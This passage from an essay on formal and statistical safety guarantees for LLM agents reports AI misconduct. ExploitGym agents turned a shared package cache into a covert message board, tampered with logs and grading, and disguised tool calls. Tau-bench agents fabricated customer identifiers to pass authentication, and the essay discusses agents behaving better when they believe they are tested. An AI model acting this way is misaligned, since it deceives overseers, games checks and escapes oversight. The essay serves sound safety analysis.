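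Tran-Truong and Le then generated 400 traces for each of seven types of agent, fitted a chain to half of them and compared its predictions with the other half. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than 0.053. But the traces came from Markov chains with some noise added, so the test shows that the program can recover a chain when there is one. They say it doesn't prove that the traces of working agents are Markov. They had not yet applied the method to raw logs from benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which consists of real software issues.

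Passing both checks would not rule out the kitchen problem either. With five intermediate states, a second-order model has 120 more free parameters than a first-order one. Even if the label before the agent left the kitchen reveals whether the user had asked for help, a rough calculation suggests the merged state would need a few thousand visits before the better fit outweighed the penalty for the extra parameters. If the labels don't record the request, no comparison based on the previous label can detect the problem.

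Repeating the same task may reveal more. Tran-Truong and Le prove that if repeated runs share some hidden condition, the chance that all of them succeed is at least as high as for independent runs with the same success rate. In the earlier hidden-coin example, which is an extreme case, a 90% success rate would give a 0.9 chance of five successes in a row, compared with 0.59 for independent runs. A gap like this is an easily obtained warning that one label covers situations with different risks, but it reveals only differences among tasks that have been repeated.

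### How many runs a rare failure takes

Showing that an agent rarely fails takes a lot of data, even with perfect labels. To show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, we need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure, by the formula for failure-free runs given at the start. That is a thousand times the 30 traces behind each ProbGuard model. If one run fails, the test needs about 47,400 runs. If each run takes 30 calls to a language model, even the failure-free test takes 900,000 calls.

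Fitting a Markov chain can increase the amount of testing needed. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and the tester knows nothing about the chain except that no state has yet led directly to failure. To keep the failure probability of the whole run below 1 in 10,000, the limit for each step must be 1 in a million. Each state then needs about three million failure-free visits, not counting any adjustment for the number of states.

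A Markov chain reduces the number of test runs needed if every failure must pass through a rare intermediate state. Suppose an agent can delete a customer's records only after obtaining administrator rights, and each run offers at most one chance to obtain them. If the agent never obtains the rights in about 370 runs, the probability that it obtains them in a run is at most 0.01, with 97.5% confidence. The tester then starts another 370 runs with the rights already granted, and the agent never deletes the records, which puts the same limit on the probability of deletion once it has the rights. Multiplying the two limits bounds the overall probability of deletion at 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This takes about 740 runs, whereas testing the agent without the chain would take 30,000.

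The saving depends entirely on the Markov assumption. In the second set of runs, the tester gave the agent administrator rights, perhaps with a clean history and an ordinary task. In deployment, an agent that obtains these rights itself may have been following instructions on an attacker's web page, which may also include an instruction to delete the records. The multiplication is valid only if the second limit holds for every history that ends with administrator rights.

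The runs must also be independent. If the 30,000 runs are 100 repetitions of 300 tasks, and the outcome depends only on the task, they can only bound the share of tasks the agent fails at about 1 in 100. Outcomes may also depend on the order of the tasks. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) challenges the usual assumption that a model's results on successive tasks are independent, and uses a hidden state that changes gradually from one task to the next. A long series of successes may then come from a single favorable period, which would make it weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs.

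## What can be guaranteed if the language model is treated as unpredictable?

Logs record only what a model has done, and no one can yet bound its behavior over every possible history. A guarantee can instead assume nothing about the model. At each step the surrounding program permits certain actions, and the verifier gives each one a probability interval from 0 to 1. Actions the program doesn't permit have probability exactly 0. *SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on AI agents, suggests this approach, which treats the model as an untrusted source of proposals and surrounds it with a program simple enough to verify.

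This abstraction is more useful than the vacuous one, in which every transition probability ranges from 0 to 1, because it fixes some of those probabilities at 0. Robust value iteration puts all the probability on the most dangerous permitted action. If no sequence of permitted actions leads to failure, the bound on the probability of failure is 0 for any number of steps. If some sequence does, and none of its steps depends on a random event of known probability, the bound is 1. This result holds for every model and every prompt, including prompts that contain an attacker's instructions, provided all actions pass through the modeled interface.

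### A payment agent with one rule

Suppose an agent makes payments for a customer, and every transfer needs its own approval from a person. After login, the program reaches a step called Choose, where the model may ask for approval or end the session. The program makes the transfer if the person approves and skips it if the person refuses, then returns to Choose.

A small automaton checks the rule. It starts in the state "none", moves to "granted" when the person approves, and returns to "none" when a transfer uses up the approval. A transfer in the state "none" breaks the rule. The *product* of the workflow and the automaton pairs each step with the automaton's state just before that step runs. A search from the login then finds every pair that can occur.

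| Step, approval | What can come next | Added by a retry option |
|---|---|---|
| Login, none | Choose, none | |
| Choose, none | Ask, none; or End, none | |
| Ask, none | Transfer, granted; or Choose, none | |
| Transfer, granted | Choose, none | Transfer, none (violation) |
| End, none | nothing | |

Without the retry option, only five pairs can occur, and "Transfer, none" is not among them. The agent therefore never makes an unapproved transfer, no matter which model it uses or how long it runs.

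Suppose a developer lets the model repeat a transfer because the bank's server sometimes times out. The search then finds the path Login, Choose, Ask, Transfer, Transfer, on which the agent pays twice with one approval. A well-behaved model might retry only when the first payment had failed, but the workflow still fails the check because the check uses no information about when the model would retry.

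### Checking workflow graphs automatically

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) builds such products from existing code. Their tool extracts the workflow graph from agents built with any of four popular frameworks, translates rules into automata and searches the product for violations. They prove that if the search finds none, no run that follows the graph breaks the rules. The search can raise false alarms because it includes paths that the running program could never take, and they have not measured how often this happens.

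One of their checks deletes all steps that involve a person and tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. The retry workflow would pass, because the agent can't reach the first transfer without going through Ask. A workflow that makes the transfer even after the person says no would also pass, because the check shows only that every path to the tool goes through a step that involves a person.

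Their rule language can express a rule requiring an approval between one transfer and the next, which would catch the retry. By itself, this rule still allows a first transfer without approval. Their sample rule for approving software deployments has the same form, so an agent that deploys once without approval would satisfy it. Neither check is enough alone for the payment agent, but together they come close to the intended rule.

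Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 steps, which they wrote themselves and seeded with typical mistakes. Five had structural defects, such as a step with no way out, and ten included no person, but these figures don't show how common such mistakes are in practice. The products had at most 24 states. In one workflow, the search found a missing review that ten random runs had not exposed. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps.

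The proof assumes that the extracted graph matches what the framework will run and doesn't change during a run. In one framework, the tool treats a step as a person's if its name contains the word "human". It would raise a false alarm for a review step called "manager sign-off", and it might count a step in which a model rewrites text to sound more human as an approval.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives the evidence for this kind of checking the lowest of four certainty ratings, because it comes from a single study of 18 workflows. The paper also points out that the method needs a finite graph fixed in advance, while most deployed agents plan as they go. One can still draw a graph for such an agent, with a single step from which it may call any tool. The check then correctly reports that the agent can make a transfer without approval. To satisfy the rule,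 the program has to record approvals and reject unapproved transfers.

### Proving that the gatekeeper works

The payment product has another gap because the automaton doesn't record amounts or recipients. A person might approve 50 dollars for one recipient, and the model might then output a request for the program to send 5,000 dollars to another. The pair would still be "Transfer, granted".

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the program itself, and these properties can involve the details of each action. It uses Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about code. The proof represents the model as a procedure with no body that may return any value of the type "action". For the payment agent, an action could include an amount and a recipient, and the proof would have to cover every such value.

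The proof compares two state machines that receive the same actions. One is a specification, and Dafny proves that no sequence of actions makes it produce an external effect that breaks the policy. The other describes the program. Every step of the program must correspond to a step of the specification, and if the specification's step obeys the policy, the program's step must obey it too. By induction, every run of the program then obeys the policy. The same one-way matching justifies interval models, but this proof never lists the states, so there may be infinitely many.

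Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. Users must still trust the policy, the definitions that link the two machines, Dafny and its compiler, and a short piece of code that passes the model's actions to the program. Language models wrote the specification and the proof. Dafny can reject a wrong proof, but it can't detect whether the policy fails to express what people wanted.

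That risk is considerable when models write the rules. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translated planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o's translations were well-formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

### Several agents and their locks

Agents that work at the same time can also block each other. If one agent holds a file and waits for a server while another holds the server and waits for the file, neither can continue. This is a *deadlock*, and it may depend on an order of events that never comes up in testing.

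In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a coordination protocol for each task. The protocol determines which agent may lock which resource, who may send messages to whom, and in what order. Where an agent must choose, such as between approving a draft and asking for changes, the protocol lists the options as "either/or" branches. A model checker for TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems, then tries every branch in combination with every possible timing. If it finds a failure, the language model uses the failing sequence to repair the protocol.

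In one task, seven agents write a survey paper. The checker found a 97-step sequence that ended in deadlock: a researcher who had been told to revise a section asked for more data after the data analyst had finished and left. After two repairs, the checker went through 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

All 48 test tasks passed, 30 at the first attempt and the rest within four repairs. The final protocols had between 30 and 7.7 million states, and each check took less than a minute. The checks establish that the protocol can't deadlock, that two agents never hold the same lock, and that no locks or unread messages remain at the end. They cover a fixed number of agents and a limited number of waiting messages. Some hard tasks passed only after Xia and colleagues lowered that limit or simplified the protocol, so the proof may not cover all of the original task.

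These results hold for the protocol, which the agents might not follow. At run time, a monitor rejects messages and locks that the protocol doesn't declare, but it doesn't enforce the order of actions, which is given only in the prompt. The results therefore let the model choose freely at the either/or points but assume that it follows the protocol everywhere else, which makes them weaker than results that treat it as unpredictable throughout. With GPT-5 mini, 8.8% of 432 runs still ended in a deadlock or in endless activity without progress, which the checker doesn't test for. In a separate comparison on 15 tasks, repairing the protocols reduced such failures from 31.1% to 14.1% of runs.

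Xia and colleagues also tried a stricter program that handled all locks and messages for the agents. The failure rate fell to 4.5%, but only 44.7% of runs met all their objectives, compared with 81.5% under the monitor. The strict program could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

### What the program has to remember

A gatekeeper doesn't need the whole history to apply its rules. For the payment agent, it is enough to know the current step and whether an approval is outstanding. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Stateful CARS*, state exactly when such a summary is safe. Let $L(h)$ be the set of continuations that, after history $h$, can still be part of a run that obeys the rules. A summary $\phi$ is *validity-preserving* if

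$$\phi(h)=\phi(h')\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L(h)=L(h').$$

A program can check a simpler condition, which is bisimulation with the probabilities left out. Any two histories with the same summary must both be finished or both be unfinished. If they are finished, both must be valid or both invalid. If they are unfinished, each action must lead both histories to the same next summary.

Shihab and colleagues' main example is a refund agent with five possible actions and at most six steps. The agent may pay a refund only once, and only after authenticating the customer, reading the record and confirming that the customer owns the order. They enumerated all the possible action sequences, 5,461 if the customer owns the order and 5,461 if not, and confirmed that their summary meets the condition. The smallest summary that would meet it has only 21 values. A summary that leaves out the ownership result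 fails the condition, because the same refund is valid for one customer and invalid for another.

The 21 values determine which actions can still lead to a valid run, but not how likely the model is to take them, since those probabilities can depend on the full history. Shihab and colleagues therefore keep that history when calculating the probabilities, and use the summary to sample valid runs in the same proportions as the original model would produce them. The sampling is exact, but in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. An existing method that doesn't share results between histories also needed about 6% fewer sampling steps.

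### Harm that the rules permit

Suppose the payment program also lets the model close the customer's account at Choose. Closing it is sometimes right, so a rule can't forbid it outright, but it is a failure if the customer hasn't asked for it. The model may choose it with any probability from 0 to 1, so the upper bound on the probability of failure is 1. The bound would be 1 even for the most careful model, because the calculation uses no information about the model.

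A bound below 1 is possible if the harm also depends on something with a known probability. Suppose a person approves a fraudulent transfer at most 2% of the time, whatever has happened before, and the program allows three requests per session. The chance of a fraudulent transfer in a session is then at most $1-0.98^3$, or about 0.059. But the model writes the requests, so the 2% would have to hold for the most persuasive request it could produce.

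The content of a permitted action is a further problem. A program can check that a person approved an email, that the recipient is on a list, and that the text hasn't changed since approval. Whether the email is misleading depends on what it means and on what is true. Moon and Varshney exclude such questions from their guarantee.

Even a rule that looks purely procedural may depend on content. Dantas and colleagues describe tests on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, in which a guard blocked up to 94% of the agents' unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, often because they had made up customer identifiers to get past the authentication check. An automaton that records only that the agent supplied an identifier would count such a login as valid. These figures come from one study of two open models, GPT-OSS-20B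 and GLM-4-9B, and nobody has replicated them.

### What one trusted interval would add

Suppose someone could prove that at Choose, the model closes an account unasked with probability at most 0.001, whatever has happened so far. Every other choice keeps its interval from 0 to 1. If the program allows at most $k$ visits to Choose per session, the bound becomes

$$U_k=0.001+0.999\,U_{k-1}=1-0.999^k,$$

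starting from $U_0=0$. For 20 visits, this is 0.0198 instead of 1. One interval is enough because the program's rules already exclude every other route to a closed account. The worst the model can do with its remaining freedom is to return to Choose as often as possible.

The interval has to hold for every history in which the customer hasn't asked for the account to be closed, including histories an attacker wrote. Proofs over trees of possible texts cover one prompt at a time, guaranteed bounds on transformers cover regions too small to contain a different text, and transition probabilities estimated from logs are averages, which need not hold for each history. According to Moon and Varshney, the tools BEAVER, C³LLM and Lumos give bounds for specified input distributions, which an attacker need not follow.

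The interval must also describe the model with the guard in place, because blocking some actions can make others more likely. Suppose that without a guard the model would attempt an unapproved transfer with probability 0.90, close the account with probability 0.01, and do something harmless with probability 0.09. If the guard removes the transfer and the model draws again from the remaining actions, the probability that it closes the account rises to 0.10. In the refund workflow, Shihab and colleagues found that removing invalid actions one step at a time gave a distribution of runs whose total variation distance from the model's own distribution over valid runs was 0.742.

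The interval would be much easier to obtain if the model saw only a summary, as the agent of Chittepu and colleagues does. For the refund program, 21 queries with a fixed prompt would then give the probability of every action. But the model would have to decide without reading the customer's message.

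## Would a bound on the model hold for the agent in the world?

Suppose someone proved the missing interval, showing that the payment agent closes an account unasked with probability at most 0.0198 per session. That bound would be proved for a mathematical model, and it would hold for a customer's real account only if the model labels every harmful state as a failure and includes every channel through which the agent can act. The deployed agent must also be the one analyzed, and its behavior must not depend on anything the model leaves out. No calculation inside the model can establish these assumptions, because each one compares the model with something outside it.

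### Labels that miss a failure

Value iteration gives a harmful state without a failure label the same value as a safe one. If a proof correctly bounds labeled harm at 0.1% of sessions, but the agent causes unlabeled harm in 1%, up to 1.1% of sessions end in harm.

Some labels are easy to get right. Instruments can measure whether two aircraft came too close, as in the study by Katz and colleagues. But the toxicity bounds of Wadhwa and colleagues depend on an automatic classifier, which can be wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives a harder case, a genuine photograph that can mislead people when someone posts it out of context. Inspecting the picture alone cannot show whether posting it is harmful.

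A formal statement can also be wrong in a way that makes it easier to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an example from a benchmark for programs that translate mathematics into formal language. The input was a deliberately false claim that if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$ (the correct value is 45). The translator declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, so the premise is never true and the false claim becomes provable. Safety rules can fail in the same way. The rule "while logging is off, the agent deletes nothing" holds trivially in any model where logging is never off.

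### A package cache that became a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a "flag" as proof. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents could install software from a shared package repository. The minimum permissions needed to install a package also let them create directories in the repository's cache, and they used these directories as a message board.

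An abstraction of one such agent would probably include the action "install a package", which makes the package available. It would lack a variable for the contents of the cache, an action that writes to the cache, and any input from other agents. Treating the language model as unpredictable would not have fixed these omissions, because that approach still needs a correct description of what each action does.

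Leaving a communication channel out of the model can make a bound wrong by a large factor. Suppose an isolated agent finds an exploit with probability 0.001, and 1,200 agents search independently. The chance that at least one finds it is $1-0.999^{1200}$, or about 0.70. If that agent posts the exploit where all the others can read it, each agent's chance of getting it rises from 0.001 to about 0.70. METR reports that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Because the agents share information, 1,200 such runs would also not count as 1,200 independent observations in a statistical test.

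A designer who knows that the cache is shared can model it soundly without foreseeing that agents will use it as a message board. The model can let every request to the repository return any text, though this loosens the bound. Giving each agent its own repository would remove the channel, but both remedies require someone to notice the channel first.

Verified software has the same weakness. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, on many generated inputs. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime, the software that executes programs written in the language Lean. The proof had covered only the program.

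### Whether the analyzed agent is the one running

Dickson asks how someone with a proof about a DNA synthesis machine can know that the proof describes the machine on the bench, with the same circuits and no hidden backdoor. A user of a chatbot on the internet has no way to check. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspections, and he doesn't expect the leading AI companies to agree to them.

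This objection is weaker for software that people run on their own computers. They can compare cryptographic fingerprints of the program and the network's weights with those in the proof, although they must still trust the hardware. Users of a remote service have to trust the operator or an inspector.

Language-model agents also change often. New weights, an edited prompt or a different sampling setting produces a different policy. Delgrange calls training an agent first and verifying it afterwards "computationally brittle" for agents that must keep adapting. An old proof could still hold after an update if someone showed that the new agent's action probabilities stay close to the old ones in every situation. A test on typical prompts can't show this, because an update may barely change average behavior but still alter the response to a few unusual prompts. Proofs that treat the model as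 unpredictable remain valid after any change of model, but not after a change in what the tools do.

### What the agent believes about the test

The ExploitGym agents also show how behavior can depend on a belief. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They didn't submit it, because they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents instead worked on replacing the target software, altering the logs or tampering with the grading. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the transcript check, so the computed flag would have passed.

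Suppose a model records an agent's files, its network connections and whether it has the flag. It would put an agent that expects the check in the same state as one that doesn't, although the first looks for a way to tamper with the evidence and the second may submit the flag at once. The agent was wrong to expect the check, so even a perfect description of the scorer would not have predicted its behavior.

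A dependence of this kind is especially dangerous if an agent behaves better when it believes it is being tested. Suppose it believes this in every test run, and 3,000 independent runs show no failure. Its failure probability is then below 0.001 with 95% confidence, but only when it believes it is being tested. The tester has no data on how it behaves otherwise, so a sound interval for its failure probability in that case runs from 0 to 1. If, in 10% of deployed sessions, the agent believes it is not being tested, the upper limit on its overall failure probability is $0.9\times0.001+0.1\times1$, or about 0.10.

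A proof that covers every possible input still holds when an agent concludes that nobody is watching, because the agent can only draw that conclusion from its input and its weights. The proofs about small controllers cover every input within their regions. Models fitted to logs or test runs are the most likely to fail to capture how the agent behaves when it thinks it is unobserved.

The logs may be false. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their tool calls, so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The disguises were all small in scale, but a Markov chain fitted to such logs would contain transitions that never happened and omit some that did. Fitting a chain to an agent's behavior therefore requires records that the agent can't alter.

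### How small the bound has to be

Even if all these assumptions hold, a bound can be too weak to be useful. Suppose the agent fails with probability at most 0.001 at each step, whatever happened before. The bound on the probability of failure over 200 steps is then $1-0.999^{200}$, or about 18%.

| Limit per step | Allowed over 200 steps | Allowed over 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87% | over 99.9% |
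| 0.001 | 18% | 86% |
| 0.0001 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 0.00001 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

To keep the risk of failure over 200 steps below 1%, the risk at each step must be below about 1 in 20,000. Confirming this by testing at 95% confidence would require, for each abstract state, about 60,000 trials without a failure.

How low the bound on the probability of failure must be depends on the harm a failure would cause and on the number of runs. A 1% chance of a failed file edit may be acceptable if someone can undo the edit. If an agent handles a million payments a day, a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of failure per payment still allows an average of 100 failures a day.

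It is often easier to reduce the number of steps where failure is possible than to lower the limit on the probability of failure at each step. If the program's rules exclude failure at all but three of the 200 steps, a limit of 0.001 at each of those three gives a total failure probability of at most 0.3%. This is practical for a payment agent, whose dangerous actions are few and known in advance. It is less practical for an agent with a command line, which can do damage at almost any step.

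### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes guarantees of this kind for powerful AI systems. The design has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. An interval model with labeled failures and robust value iteration is a small example of this design. The British research agency ARIA took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI funding programme.

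One argument for such guarantees is that AI systems will have adversaries. An attacker searches for the rare prompt that makes an agent fail, so a low average failure rate in tests offers little protection, while a worst-case bound holds for any prompt. This argument is strong for the payment agent, because the rule on approvals holds for any text an attacker writes. An agent with internet access also lets an attacker choose among channels, and the bound covers only the channels in the model. A guarantee would be even more valuable for such an agent, but that doesn't make it easier to obtain.

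Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. He contrasts a guarantee that a system never fails with an estimate of how often it does, and says that no engineered system has the guarantee. This contrast leaves out proved bounds on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues, in a passage he quotes, ask only that the risk stay "below a conservatively specified bound". But his objection about the physical world also applies to these bounds, because they depend on a model. For example, the figure of 0.0605 for the aircraft networks depends on the assumption that pilots under an alert accelerate the wrong way 20% of the time. In a narrow task like this, engineers can choose a pessimistic value and compare it with flight records. For an assistant that advises millions of people on anything they ask, nobody can list the quantities that would need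 such values.

His example from engineering is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. About half of Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk. By these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%. That is a worthwhile improvement from a narrow proof, but the proof doesn't establish that the spacecraft will land.

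Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he says, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In reply to the essay on the Alignment Forum, a reader called this a straw man because the proposals include narrower goals, such as a synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine needs only a program that compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences, not a simulated body. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, so Dickson's objection still applies to the goal of preventing all harmful DNA.

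He also objects that data about the starting conditions would be hard to collect. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map one-millionth of a human brain, and he expects the data for most AI threats to be just as hard to collect. A bound over a region of starting states requires much less data. The aircraft bound holds for every state 40 seconds before the encounter, provided that the state lies within the modeled ranges, so the exact state does not have to be measured. This answers the objection for systems with a few well-understood variables. For an assistant, a region wide enough to include every person it might talk to would probably give a bound close to 1.

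Delgrange, who favors such guarantees, agrees that the assumptions behind current methods "collapse" in open-ended settings, and proposes *foundation world models* that the agent keeps revising. If a delivery robot finds a corridor blocked, for example, a language model writes a new description of the warehouse as a program that a model checker can read. The checker looks for violations of the safety rules, the language model corrects the program, and the robot acts and collects observations. The verifier also tracks how well the world model fits reality, and can reject a risky change of policy or send the robot to gather more data.

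The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its main attraction is treating the quality of the world model as something to measure continually. But a program written after a few observations is a hypothesis, and a proof about it protects the robot only if the hypothesis is right. The robot may discover a mistake by having an accident that the proof ruled out. Engineers could limit the possible mistakes in advance in a warehouse with fixed walls and a short list of moving objects, but they would have little basis for such limits in a new environment.

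Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for a language-model agent's whole task. The guarantees from runtime monitoring covered only single steps or short horizons.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a different problem with confining AI to narrow tasks. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Building only verified tools would be uncompetitive, so other developers would presumably build generally capable AI anyway. On this view, proofs about narrow tools are worth having but leave most of the risk from general systems in place.

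### What cheaper proofs change

Supporters of formal methods have long expected AI to do much of the proving. In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help much with models and specifications.

Proving software correct has since come to require much less human labor. Experts took years to verify the operating-system kernel seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the output at a billion lines for the proof assistant Rocq. Nobody has to read them all to trust the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if a language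 model produces nonsense, a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The specification in this project was unusually simple. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a modeled RISC-V processor running Linux. The same requirement applies to every library, and the test programs came from an existing Google project, so nobody had to work out what each library is supposed to do. Ruling out errors that attackers often exploit is a substantial gain. But the requirement doesn't cover whether a program does what it is supposed to do, so a payment program that sends money to the wrong person and exits normally would still meet it.

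For agents, proofs that are easy to produce help most with the software around the model. A developer could verify a gatekeeper for each new set of tools, as Moon and Varshney did for one small framework. Machine-checked proofs could also catch mistakes in verification methods themselves, such as the softmax limit that Bacci and Parker printed incorrectly or the intervals that Nazeri and colleagues undercounted. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't reduce the number of cells in a grid, and it can't establish a narrow interval for a language model whose behavior actually varies widely between histories with the same label.

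Language models can write specifications and models too, but the results often describe the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus report a test in which Claude was asked to model how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement. It produced essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading language models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. In another study, an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled 89.5% of the time but had the right meaning only 60.5% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in concluding that specification needs experts, but the figures come from academic studies.

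They suggest a test for some of these errors that takes little effort: run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. A monitor can similarly compare each step an agent takes with the agent's abstraction and report any transition whose upper limit is 0. A single such transition proves that the abstraction is unsound. In a model of the ExploitGym agents where the repository returns only packages, the first message from another agent would have been such a transition. But the monitor can detect only what it records, and a long series of steps that fit the model doesn't prove that the next one will.
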